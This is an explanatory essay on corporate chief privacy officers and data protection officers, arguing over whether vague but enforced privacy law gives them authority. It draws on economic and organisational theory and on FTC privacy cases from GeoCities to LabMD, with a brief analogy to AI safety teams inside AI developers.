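# Chief Privacy Officers, Vague Privacy Law and the Power of Internal Advocates

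## The claim about vague law and strong privacy officers

A chief privacy officer (CPO) is the senior manager responsible for how a company treats personal information. Large American companies began to appoint CPOs around 2000, usually without being legally required to. The European counterpart is the data protection officer (DPO), whose appointment, tasks and independence are set by statute. Both are internal advocates, employees whose job is to promote a public value such as privacy in a firm with other main goals.

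Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, conducted about a hundred interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* (2013), they reported being surprised to find that privacy officers had the most power, and the most say in company strategy, in Germany and the United States.

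Germany and the United States have very different privacy laws. Germany passed a general data protection statute in 1977 and has long required companies above a certain size to appoint a data protection officer. The United States has separate laws for fields such as credit reporting and health care, and only a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices for much of the rest of the economy. France and Spain worked under the same European directive as Germany, but privacy officers there had less standing.

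*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) proposes that strong privacy offices arose "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity". On this account, American and German companies needed their own experts to interpret broad mandates. French and Spanish companies faced detailed rules on registering databases and using data, and looked to the regulator to interpret them. The article calls its lessons tentative. The publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, is worded more confidently, and simply sorts the countries into those with "more ambiguous regulation" and those with more rules.

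Germany doesn't fit that sorting neatly, because Bamberger and Mulligan themselves describe German law as more comprehensive and detailed than the American ban. But in both countries companies still had to work out how the law applied to them, and German data protection agencies mostly advised and could not issue binding regulations. "Vague" here means vaguer than the law in France and Spain.

### The officers and the laws

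The IAPP, the trade association of privacy professionals, condensed its *Chief Privacy Officer Sample Job Description* (2014) from real job descriptions. The CPO it describes checks planned products against the law and the company's own policies, and writes privacy impact assessments, which are structured studies of what a project will do with people's data. The officer also trains staff, vets suppliers, answers complaints, tries to limit the damage after a leak, reports to the board or the chief executive, and works with regulators and consumer groups. These are the duties employers hope an officer will cover, and nobody does all of them in a single week.

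A privacy officer's daily work can be more mundane. In EDUCAUSE's *A Day in the Life of a Chief Privacy Officer* (2017), Geoffrey Nathan, then the privacy officer of Wayne State University, describes spending a lot of time finding out which policies the university lacked, drafting them and steering them through committees. Nathan reported to both the head of information technology and the general counsel, and went to both their staff meetings. One consultation was about how to connect the Ethernet cables of a server that held DNA data. A university launches fewer products than a company does, but company privacy officers probably have a similar mix of drafting, persuading and occasional emergencies.

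A DPO attends many of the same meetings as a CPO but has a different legal status. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a DPO must at minimum advise the organisation and its staff on their duties, monitor whether they comply, advise on impact assessments, and deal with the regulator. The company may not instruct the DPO on how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing so. It must also let the DPO report directly to the highest level of management. An American CPO generally has none of these protections. But the DPO's listed tasks don't include the power to stop a product, so a company can still ignore a DPO's advice.

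The main American privacy enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency responsible for consumer protection and competition. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. According to the FTC (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or act likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test mentions personal data, so a company that wants to share its customers' locations has to judge for itself whether the injury would be "substantial". If the FTC objects, the company can fight the case or settle by accepting a consent order, a binding agreement that often lasts 20 years.

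European law developed differently. The European Union's 1995 directive on data protection set goals for member states' national laws and left each state to write its own statute and set its own sanctions. It required companies to notify the regulator before they processed personal data automatically, although a state could waive this for a company that appointed an independent data protection official. The GDPR replaced the directive on 25 May 2018. It binds companies directly in every member state, imposes no general duty to notify, and requires many organisations to appoint a DPO. Bamberger and Mulligan did their interviews while the directive was in force, so the years since 2018 provide a new test of their argument.

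### Vagueness, likelihood of enforcement and penalty

H. Jeff Smith, a management scholar, studied seven American companies in 1994 and found executives neglecting privacy. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, he blamed the ambiguity of American law. Two decades later, the same ambiguity was credited with helping privacy officers. Both judgements could be correct, because other things about the law may also have mattered. When Smith did his research, the FTC had not yet become an active privacy regulator.

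Vagueness, likelihood of enforcement and penalty are separate properties of a legal duty, and each can change without the others. A duty is vague when it is unclear what conduct it requires. The likelihood of enforcement is the chance that a regulator, or someone with a right to sue, will act against a company that breaks it. The penalty is what the company then suffers, whether fines, years under a consent order or lost customers.

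Real laws combine vague duties, specific rules and penalties in different ways. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained both a checklist rule, the duty to notify, which a company could meet by completing specified steps, and a vague duty to take "appropriate" security measures. Section 5 of the FTC Act is vague and the FTC enforces it, yet the direct penalty for a first breach can be light. The civil penalties that the FTC describes mostly apply to breaking an existing order or a specific rule, or to knowingly repeating conduct that the agency has already condemned in a litigated case.

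Brightsleep, an invented company, sells an app that tracks how people sleep. Its sales team wants to pass users' bedtimes and locations to advertisers, and its privacy officer objects.

Suppose first that the law forbids "unfair" uses of customer data, and that a regulator brings cases against several app makers every year. Nobody at Brightsleep can look up whether the deal is fair, but the privacy officer has read the recent cases, talks to people at the regulator and can guess how the next case will go. Executives can overrule the officer, but they would be going against the best forecast they have. So the officer gets a say over the product itself, and might persuade the sales team to leave out the locations. The sales team can also use the vagueness, by hiring a lawyer to argue that the deal is fair.

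If the law instead ordered Brightsleep to register each database and list its purposes, with inspectors who fined any company that failed to, a junior lawyer could fill in the form. Once it was filed, the company would have met its duty, and the officer would have no legal ground left for arguing about the advertisers. But a precise law can also reduce an officer's authority while improving customers' privacy. A flat ban on selling location data, for example, would leave the officer less to decide but protect users better than most officers could.

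In the final case, the law uses the word "unfair" again, but there is no regulator. The privacy officer can give the same warning as before, but the sales team can truthfully reply that no company has ever suffered for such a deal. Smith's seven companies seem to have been close to this position.

The officer's influence also depends on the size of the penalty. If the regulator always acted but could fine Brightsleep only €5,000, the company could ignore the officer's forecast even though it was accurate. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, a figure that the law professor Daniel Solove expected to "register on the CEO's radar". Whether it does depends partly on how often regulators impose fines near that maximum.

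The claim worth testing is therefore that vague law adds to a privacy officer's authority when enforcement is likely and damaging enough for executives to want a forecast of it. This is narrower than the claim that vague law makes privacy officers strong.

### Four premises

People who worry about advanced AI have an interest in this claim too. Developers of the most capable models employ frontier AI safety teams, staff who assess and reduce severe risks from those models, and these teams are internal advocates in much the same position as privacy officers. Getting from the interviews to a lesson for AI takes four premises:

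1. Privacy officers in some countries had more authority than privacy officers in others.
2. Legal duties that were vague but enforced were a cause of that authority.
3. The officers' authority changed products and the use of data.
4. The same conditions can hold for AI safety teams.

The last of these is not Bamberger and Mulligan's. When Solove interviewed them about the book, they predicted that privacy officers' workload would come to include questions about machine learning and AI.

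Each premise could be false on its own, with different consequences for policy. If privacy officers had authority but products stayed the same, a legislature that copied the American approach would raise the status of privacy staff and achieve little else. If officers did change products but vagueness had nothing to do with their authority, it would be sensible to copy the enforcement and write the duty as clearly as possible.

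A privacy officer has authority, in the sense used here, if the officer can change, delay or stop something the business would otherwise do. The main evidence of authority comes from interviews, but people have reasons to rate their own influence highly. The findings also depend on who is interviewed. For their first American study, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed CPOs whom peers had identified as industry leaders. Such a sample can show what a strong privacy office looks like, but it provides little evidence of how common one is. Surveys reach more ordinary officers and can count staff, budgets and reporting lines, though these are only proxies for authority. Conflicts between privacy staff and management are better evidence, because an outsider can sometimes see who gave way. However, few of them become public, and those few are unlikely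 to be typical.

Economic and sociological theory can establish whether it makes sense that vague law would strengthen privacy officers, and in particular whether companies facing an uncertain duty would do more or less than the law requires. Legal records show how vague the duties were and what regulators did when companies breached them. History can show whether companies created privacy posts after a run of enforcement, which would support the claim, or after scandals in the press, in which case publicity alone may have prompted them.

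Comparisons between countries provide the most direct evidence about the cause, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Bamberger and Mulligan studied five countries, which differ in far more than the vagueness of their privacy law. The influences they list include privacy advocates, the media, laws that force companies to disclose data breaches, the growth of a privacy profession and, in Germany, the works councils that represent employees. Five countries are too few to separate so many possible causes. Mulligan and Bamberger do argue against one simple alternative, concluding in *The Modern Privacy Function* that a legal requirement to have a CPO is unlikely to be enough on its own to embed privacy in a firm's daily work.

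Evidence about whether privacy officers change products and data use has to come from outside the privacy office. A researcher who spends time in a company can watch whether a privacy review, the internal check of a product before launch, ever alters a design. Engineers and designers can say whether they hear from the privacy team. Without such evidence, it is hard to rule out symbolic compliance, in which a company has the policies, office and paperwork but treats data the same way as before. Measurements from outside the company, such as counts of the tracking tools on websites before and after a new law, can show that conduct changed. They usually cannot show that a privacy officer contributed, since the company might have acted on its lawyers' advice or changed because a supplier changed its own practices.

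The final premise, about AI safety teams, rests on analogy, so evidence about privacy cannot settle it. The closest evidence comes from studies of responsible AI staff, who work on issues such as fairness inside technology companies, and from cases in which AI safety staff clashed with their employers. Beyond that, one has to compare the two fields by asking whether AI developers are under a vague duty, who would enforce it, and what a developer would lose by breaking it. How easily a regulator can observe a company's conduct may matter just as much. The FTC can compare what a company has promised its customers with what it does, but a regulator would find that comparison much harder for a model that the developer uses only internally.

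## What theory predicts when the law is uncertain

A company that is unsure what the law requires might do more than it thinks necessary, to be safe, or it might decide that safety costs too much and do nothing. Economists have worked out when each choice is cheaper. Sociologists have asked who inside an organisation gains from uncertainty about the law, which is more relevant to privacy officers.

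### How much care a company takes

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) modelled a company that has to act before it knows where a court will draw the line. The FTC's Bureau of Economics issued the paper, and a journal published the argument as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). They found that uncertainty has two opposing effects. The company has less reason to take care because it may escape liability even if it takes little, but it also has more reason to take care because doing so lowers the chance that the court will find it liable at all.

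The simplest version of the model has a fixed fine. Suppose that a court fines Brightsleep, the invented sleep-tracking company, 30 if it took less care than the law required. Brightsleep chooses a level of care x, measured by its cost. It doesn't know the required level S, but believes that S follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10. It then minimises

x + 30 × P(S > x),

which is the cost of its care plus the fine times the chance that its care falls short. If Brightsleep knew that S was exactly 10, it would spend 10 and never pay the fine. The table gives its best choice as the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible standards are spread, increases.

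| Standard deviation | Best level of care | Chance of a fine | Care plus expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 1% | 12.6 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 9% | 19.4 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 27% | 24.2 |
| 15 | 0 | 75% | 22.4 |

With a standard deviation of 1, raising care from 10 to 11 cuts the chance of a fine from 50 to 16 percent and saves about 10 in expected fines, far more than the extra care costs. Brightsleep therefore raises care to about 12.2, where another unit would save less than it costs. A wider spread at first makes a larger margin worthwhile, and the best level of care peaks at about 17, when the standard deviation is about 7. It then declines to almost 15 before dropping abruptly to zero when the standard deviation reaches a little under 11. With a standard deviation of 15, for example, no unit of care lowers the chance of a fine by more than 2.7 percentage points. That reduction is worth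 0.8, less than the unit costs, so Brightsleep does best to spend nothing.

A company's effort can therefore rise when the law is moderately vague and stop when it is extremely vague. How vague the law must be before effort drops depends on the penalty. If the fine were 60 instead of 30, Brightsleep would do best to spend 24.5 when the standard deviation is 15.

Whether Brightsleep takes care also depends on how often the regulator acts. With a standard deviation of 1, it keeps taking care as long as the regulator pursues at least about 41 percent of breaches. With a standard deviation of 10, that threshold rises to about 94 percent. At least in this example, a vague law needs much more enforcement than a clear one to make a company take any care. The exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously. A standard deviation of 15, for instance, implies a 25 percent chance that the law requires no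 care at all, which favors a company that does nothing.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the breach. Calfee and Craswell compared two ways of setting damages. Under the first, a company in breach pays for all the harm it causes, including harm it could have caused lawfully. Even a slight breach is then expensive, and uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. Under the second, the company pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, so a slight breach costs almost nothing and uncertainty leads only to too little care. A 20-year consent order is more like the first rule, because a company that narrowly misses the standard can still end up under one. Calfee and Craswell also showed that a company that dislikes risk has more reason to take extra care under the first rule. They counted care beyond the socially best level as waste,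 though a privacy advocate might welcome it.

Managers probably do not calculate like this. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* compared nursing-home managers' expectations about sanctions with how well their homes complied, and found that the total expected cost of sanctions did not explain compliance. Expecting inspectors to detect a breach had some effect, but expecting a severe sanction had none. Chief executives of for-profit homes were no more responsive to expected sanctions than those of non-profit homes. The model shows that a sensible company could respond to vague law in either direction, but it would be rash to use it to predict what a particular company will do.

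### Vague words and unpredictable decisions

The standard deviation in the example measures how poorly a company can predict a decision, not how vague the statute's wording is.

Legal scholars usually discuss the wording of laws as a choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, for example by banning the sale of location data. A standard such as "unfair" gets its content afterwards, when a court or agency judges what a company did. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, since either a rule or a standard can run to one line or a hundred pages.

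A lawmaker who writes a rule investigates once, in advance, what companies ought to do, while a standard leaves each company to work that out for itself or pay somebody to. Rules therefore tend to cost less when thousands of companies do much the same thing, and standards tend to cost less when situations are rare or varied. This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's account of American and German companies.

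But research on nursing homes suggests that a standard is not necessarily harder to predict than a rule. In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, one of which called for a "homelike environment". Most American inspectors had to check homes against more than a thousand federal and state regulations. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit that they expected the Australian standards to be unreliable and felt embarrassed describing them to American regulators.

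To find out, they had an experienced nurse rate 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria alongside the official team of two or three inspectors, without discussing the standards with them. For each standard, the nurse and the team separately decided whether the home had met it, needed to take action or needed to take urgent action. Their total scores for the homes had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the "homelike environment" standard, they gave the same rating in 88 percent of homes.

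American studies had found much less agreement. In one group of 20 homes, state inspectors and a federal team that came about a month later reported 437 deficiencies and agreed on 8 percent of them. In 21 Tennessee homes, the second team came a day later and cited only 25 percent of the regulations that the first team had cited. The best American result came from a study in which the two teams visited at the same time and agreed on 58 percent of the deficiencies.

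These percentages are not directly comparable, because the Australian ones include cases where both sides agreed that a home had met a standard, while the American ones count only faults. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that the Australian raters agreed on failures as often as on passes, and that fewer than half the homes passed on 12 of the 31 standards. They also concede that all the studies were small and flawed, that their conclusion might be wrong, and that a longer list of rules gives inspectors more ways to file the same fault under different headings. Harkins reviewed later research and also found American inspection results unreliable, which supports the American half of the comparison.

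Braithwaite and Braithwaite explain the difference using the 103 inspections their team observed. American inspectors couldn't keep a thousand regulations in mind, so they tended to form an overall impression of a home and then look for a regulation to cite. The long list therefore gave them more discretion than a short one would have. Australian teams could go through all 31 standards one by one, and had to explain each rating to the home's managers. It also helped that 93 percent of Australian directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. All this discussion seems to have given the broad words a fairly settled meaning.

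Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10 percent or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems on their first visits.

A company under a vague privacy statute may still have a good idea of what the regulator will do, especially if they talk often, while a company under detailed rules may have very little idea if inspectors apply them haphazardly. Sorting countries by the wording of their laws could therefore misjudge how uncertain companies were. The nursing homes also show the weakness of checklist rules. Managers told the researchers, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game," and some described keeping records that would satisfy inspectors whatever care the residents were getting.

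### Who gains from uncertainty

The French sociologist Michel Crozier began to survey state tobacco factories in 1956. Musselin (2024) explains in *Michel Crozier* that he thought of power as part of a relationship, in which people have power over those who need their cooperation and can't take it for granted. In the factories, written rules settled almost everything, and seniority decided who got which job. The main exception was machine breakdowns, which nobody could predict and only the maintenance workers could repair. Production workers and their supervisors therefore depended on people who had no formal authority over them.

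Crozier concluded in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* that whoever controls a remaining source of uncertainty gains power over everyone it affects, and that this power is greater when such sources are few. If so, a vague privacy law would give a privacy officer the most power in a company where little else was uncertain. In a start-up that doesn't know whether it will have customers next year, the officer would have to compete for influence with people who can reduce more urgent uncertainties.

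The factory supervisors are more like privacy officers under a checklist rule. Their job had shrunk to checking that others followed the rules, which left them nothing to bargain with, and most had lost interest in their work. Crozier noticed that experts keep their power only while nobody can turn their task into a routine. A privacy officer who writes a clear internal guide to what regulators will accept helps the company, but makes it easier for colleagues to manage without them.

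David Hickson and four colleagues at the University of Alberta turned Crozier's idea into a general theory of why some departments have more say than others. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971), they argued that a department's power comes from the division of labour in the organisation. A powerful department can cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace and is central, meaning that other departments' work depends on it.

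For a privacy officer, this means three conditions must hold: the uncertainty matters to the company, the officer can reduce it, and nobody else can reduce it equally well. Enforcement and penalties determine whether the first condition holds. The second rules out officers who can only answer "it depends." It probably also rules out situations where the law is so vague, or the regulator so erratic, that even an expert can't predict the next case.

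Some evidence supports the theory, but none of it comes from privacy offices. The Alberta team tested it in small breweries and packaging factories, chosen because they all had the same departments, which were easy to understand. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled that the results were clear and said he thought the team's paper became popular because it put an intuitively obvious idea into a usable form. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version.

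Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. Organisations need things that outsiders control, such as money, materials or official approval, and the people who secure those things gain influence inside. For a privacy officer, the resource might be the regulator's goodwill. The regulator has to be powerful, but the law doesn't have to be vague, because an agency with a precise statute and heavy fines could also strengthen an employee it trusted. If privacy officers had authority wherever regulators were powerful, however clear the law was, resource dependence would explain that authority better than legal ambiguity does.

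### Authority without care, and care without authority

A privacy officer's power, the subject of the sociologists' prediction, can grow while the company's effort, the subject of the economists' prediction, falls. Suppose that Brightsleep faces a standard deviation of 10 and plans to spend 16 on care. Its privacy officer studies the recent cases and establishes that the required level is close to 10, which reduces the standard deviation to 1. Brightsleep can now cut its care to 12.2, and its expected total cost falls from 24.2 to 12.6. The advice was worth 11.6 to the company, which gives it good reason to consult the officer again, but customers get less protection than they would have without it.

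If the officer had instead found that the required level was close to 20, Brightsleep would have raised its care to 22.2. In both cases, the company values the forecast. An officer who also wants to protect customers has to argue for more care than the law requires, using the standing gained from good forecasts.

A company can also take more care without giving anyone inside it more authority. It might just ask a law firm for a memo and tell its engineers to collect less data. A law firm with many clients may have seen more of the regulator's cases than any single privacy officer, and some of its partners may once have worked for the regulator. The officer's advantages are knowing the products and being there before their design is settled. If those advantages matter little, outside lawyers can replace the officer, and vague law mainly brings business to law firms.

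The company can instead try to get rid of the uncertainty. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that uncertainty harms companies when regulators are more likely to pursue worse violations or punish them more severely. A company gets no reward for doing far more than the law turns out to require, but it suffers more for falling far short than for falling slightly short. They are therefore not surprised that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. American nursing homes did something similar when they complained of inconsistent ratings and asked for tighter standards. But the paper also argues that companies can gain from vagueness if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans.

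The sociologist Lauren Edelman has argued that companies can also influence what a vague standard comes to mean through their own practices. Companies that ask for clarity often want a particular answer. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, observes that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral about who gains and who loses. A company's privacy officer may well draft such a request, even though a clear rule would leave the officer with less to interpret.

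## What the FTC's cases required of companies

A privacy officer's forecasts were useful only if someone could predict what the FTC would do, and the wording of Section 5 was little help. Congress created the agency in 1914 to protect competition. In 1938, Congress added Section 5's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which the FTC later used against false advertising and dangerous products.

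### How an advertising law came to cover privacy

According to Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), websites began to post privacy policies in the late 1990s. Few laws required the policies, but companies wanted to reassure customers and persuade Congress that it need not legislate. Only 2 percent of websites had any kind of privacy notice in 1998, but by 2001 virtually all of the most popular commercial sites did. The FTC encouraged companies to write their own rules and then held them to those rules, much as it required advertising claims to be true.

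Airline passengers tried to enforce privacy policies as contracts, suing airlines that had shared their records with the government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They lost, mainly because they couldn't show damages. Suits under other laws also failed, including a wiretapping claim against the advertising company DoubleClick. The FTC could call a broken promise deceptive without proving that anyone had lost money, so enforcement fell to it almost by default.

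Deception suited broken promises better than unfairness, the other test in Section 5. A misleading promise only had to be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices or actions. Unfairness was harder to prove because the FTC had to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

If Brightsleep promises never to share locations and then sells them, its privacy officer can predict the outcome of a deception case fairly easily. The outcome is harder to predict if the company promises nothing, because the FTC then has to argue that users are substantially injured when an advertiser knows their bedtime, and that getting the app for free doesn't make up for it. Solove and Hartzog observe that the agency at first seemed limited to enforcing the promises a company had chosen to make. A cautious lawyer could therefore reduce the company's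 risk by having it promise less.

### From complaint to consent order

Most investigations are not public. The FTC's privacy division had about 46 staff in 2013, and the agency depended heavily on consumers, journalists and advocacy groups to point out possible violations. If the staff conclude that a company has broken the law, they draft a complaint and an order. The commissioners then vote on whether they have "reason to believe" there was a violation, which is a lower standard than finding that there was one. The company can contest the complaint before an administrative judge or in federal court, or sign a consent order without admitting anything.

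Nearly every company signs the proposed order. The FTC then usually invites public comments for 30 days before making the order final. The comments seem to have little effect. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that had filed a complaint about Google's Buzz service, objected in *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011) that the agency changed nothing in response to the comments.

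A first violation usually brings no fine, so a company's financial risk comes mostly from breaching an order. The maximum penalty per violation was $11,000 in 1998, $16,000 by 2009 and $53,088 in 2025, and when a practice affects millions of users, the number of violations is open to argument. Even so, among more than 170 privacy settlements, Solove and Hartzog found only one fine for breaching an earlier order that rested on Section 5 alone. Google paid that fine, $22.5 million, in 2012 for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. It was the FTC's largest privacy fine up to then and equaled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue.

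The order itself is probably a greater deterrent than the fine. Of the 154 orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 86 had 20-year terms. They suggest that companies fear two decades of outside assessments, though they don't measure that fear.

The likelihood of a case also varied between companies. The FTC brought nine privacy complaints in 2002 and 24 in 2012, so an ordinary business was very unlikely to face one. A famous company with angry users and an advocacy group scrutinizing it faced a much greater risk. If vague law strengthened privacy officers because the FTC enforced it, the effect should have been concentrated in large, visible companies. Most of the leading officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed worked at such companies.

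### How the demands grew

The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998 against GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for more than two million members. Its membership form asked for "optional" details such as income and marital status. According to the FTC, GeoCities said it would not release these details without permission, but they reached outside marketers. The FTC also said GeoCities gave the impression that it ran a children's club, when volunteers ran it and kept the children's information.

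Any lawyer could have warned GeoCities not to make false statements to its members, but the remedy was harder to predict. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (1998), the order included "fencing-in" provisions, which go beyond the violation to prevent future ones. GeoCities had to post a privacy notice, train its staff and volunteers, and get a parent's consent before collecting information from children 12 or under. Industry guidelines already recommended parental consent, but no federal law required it. InternetNews reported in *GeoCities Settles with FTC on Kids’ Data Complaint* that the FTC had asked Congress for such a law earlier that month. InternetNews also quoted Deirdre Mulligan, then a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who was pleased that the agency was using its existing power.

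GeoCities paid no fine, but its shares, which had started trading that week, were down about 15 percent on the afternoon of the announcement, according to InternetNews' *GeoCities Settles With FTC Over Privacy Violations*. A newly listed internet stock could fall that much for many reasons, but executives at other companies may have noticed the drop.

The drug company Eli Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take medicines such as the antidepressant Prozac. In June 2001 an employee wrote a program to announce that the service was closing, and the message accidentally showed all 669 subscribers' addresses in the "To:" line. Lilly's privacy policy said that the company "respects the privacy of visitors" and mentioned security measures such as encryption. In *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), the FTC read this as an implied promise to take appropriate steps to keep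 the information confidential. It alleged that Lilly broke the promise by failing to train staff, supervise an inexperienced programmer or test the program first.

Lilly could hardly have known that a sentence on its website committed it to testing its software. It had also violated some of its own written policies, and the FTC used that against it. The FTC explained that the settlement required a four-stage security program, in which Lilly had to put named personnel in charge, identify risks, review the program in writing every year, and adjust it. An order under a vague statute had thus created a job inside the company. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that had brought the breach to the FTC's attention, also wanted a fine and compensation for the subscribers. E-TIPS's *Eli Lilly Fined for Accidental Disclosure of Personal Information* (2002) reports that Lilly later paid $160,000 to a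 group of states over the same email.

Sears told customers more about its tracking than Lilly had about its practices, but the FTC still issued an order against it. In 2007 and 2008, Sears paid people $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software recorded nearly everything they did online, including bank statements and drug prescriptions on other companies' secure pages. The user agreement described this starting at about the 75th line, in a box that displayed ten lines at a time. Users had to tick a box saying they had read and accepted the agreement. In *In the Matter of Sears Holdings Management Corporation* (2009), the FTC acknowledged that the software worked "substantially as described" in the agreement, but called the practice deceptive because the disclosure was inadequate.

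In 2007, a company lawyer could reasonably have believed that an accurate agreement, accepted by the customer, was enough. Lawyers writing for Mondaq (2009) found it most striking that the FTC had acted against Sears, a company that "had fully disclosed" what it did. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2009), the order required Sears to describe any future tracking software on a separate screen and get express consent before anyone installed it.

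By 2017, that clear rule required Sears to give prominent notice and get express consent even for a shopping app that remembered what a customer had put in the cart. Sears petitioned for a change, and the FTC agreed in its *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* that neither side had foreseen how important mobile apps would become. Several public comments opposed the change. The agency exempted data about how customers used the app itself and kept the stricter terms for broader tracking. A rule written for one kind of software had become a nuisance in less than a decade, which supports the case for leaving some of the details to people inside the company.

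The FTC's case against Google concerned Buzz, a social network that Google built into Gmail in 2010. Google offered users two buttons, and the FTC alleged that some people who clicked the one reading "Nah, go to my inbox" were still included in parts of the network. It also alleged that Google had not adequately told those who joined that the contacts they emailed most would be public by default. For some users, these contacts included patients or former spouses. Google's privacy policy had promised to ask for consent before using information for a new purpose.

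As with GeoCities, the violation was easier to foresee than the remedy. For the first time, the FTC required a company, Google, to set up a comprehensive privacy program, with an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settlement with Google Establishes New Norm for Privacy Enforcement* (2011), a law firm's note to clients, Google had to make one or more employees responsible for the program, identify foreseeable privacy risks, and design and test "reasonable" controls. Deciding which risks were foreseeable and which controls were reasonable took judgement. The order therefore guaranteed that somebody would do a privacy officer's work, though it did not guarantee that executives would listen to that person.

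The assessments may have been weaker than they sounded. A critic writing for the IAPP (2018) pointed out that an audit measures a company against criteria set in advance, while these assessments could use the company's own standards. An assessor might then certify a privacy program as reasonable because the company said it was. The critic also thought that companies could commit more than one violation without penalty, since a second violation often fell outside the terms of the first settlement.

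### Common law or discretion

Outsiders had to work out the law from documents like these. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements came to work like common law, which judges build up case by case, even though each was legally just a contract between the FTC and a company. Privacy lawyers read them as closely as investors read statements from the chairman of the Federal Reserve. One of these lawyers, Christopher Wolf, told Solove and Hartzog that he read every order as soon as it came out to learn what conduct the FTC considered illegal and what it considered good practice. In their account, the standards became specific enough over time to resemble rules.

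Critics reply that a settlement lacks the features of a useful precedent. Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, and Jan Rybnicek argued this about Section 5 in general, and Semendyai (2016), in *Due Process and the FTC’s Fair and Reasonable Approach to Data Protection*, applied the argument to privacy and data security. The FTC need not follow its earlier settlements, which contain its allegations without a full defence from the company, and no judge has tested either side's case. New commissioners can also change the agency's position. Wright described how his own arrival and two departures had reversed its position on unfairness in another area of law. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law”* adds that civil courts have been developing an actual common law of data security, which probably differs from what the FTC's process produces.

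Much of this dispute concerns whether settlements bind the FTC, but a privacy officer has more use for knowing whether they help predict what the agency will do. The four cases suggest that settlements helped a good deal when a company's conduct resembled conduct the FTC had already challenged. After Sears, for example, no company could safely hide extensive tracking in a user agreement. Settlements helped less in predicting new kinds of cases, because an officer who had studied GeoCities could not have deduced Lilly's duty to test its software.

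Settlements also show only part of the line between legal and illegal conduct. The Lilly complaint lists several failures together, so a reader can't tell whether poor training alone would have broken the law. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff wouldn't bring a close data security case to the commissioners. If so, the published cases involve conduct well over the line, and a company that avoids everything in them may be doing more than the FTC would have required. The extra caution is good for customers, and the officer who recommends it can cite real cases.

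### Wyndham and LabMD

Two companies refused to settle, and their cases let courts decide how vague the law could be. Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times between 2008 and 2010, stole more than 619,000 records and made over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had used no firewalls or encryption and had not changed default passwords. Wyndham answered that without published rules it could not know with "ascertainable certainty" what security the law required.

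Wyndham argued that it lacked fair notice of what the FTC required, but it lost in a federal district court in 2014 and on appeal in 2015. Both courts pointed to the FTC's earlier complaints and settlements as a source of notice. The appeals court also remarked that, after two break-ins, Wyndham could have guessed that its security might fail a cost-benefit test. The FTC's allegations about Wyndham's passwords made it a poor company to bring this argument, and the decisions do not show that a more careful company would have known whether its security was adequate under the law.

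Semendyai agrees with the result but thinks the courts relied on the wrong documents. He thinks a duty to be reasonable already gives fair notice because a company can follow the security industry's accepted practices. This makes professional opinion part of the law. When enough companies adopt a safeguard on their security staff's advice, the FTC has better grounds for calling its absence unreasonable, and security staff elsewhere gain an argument for adopting it.

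An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, installed a file-sharing program that exposed a document with details of about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC's commissioners overruled an administrative judge, found the lab's security unfair, and ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In 2018 a federal appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that the lab had acted unfairly, but threw out the order. The order didn't tell LabMD to stop doing anything specific, and the judges thought no court could fairly punish a company for failing to meet such a vague standard.

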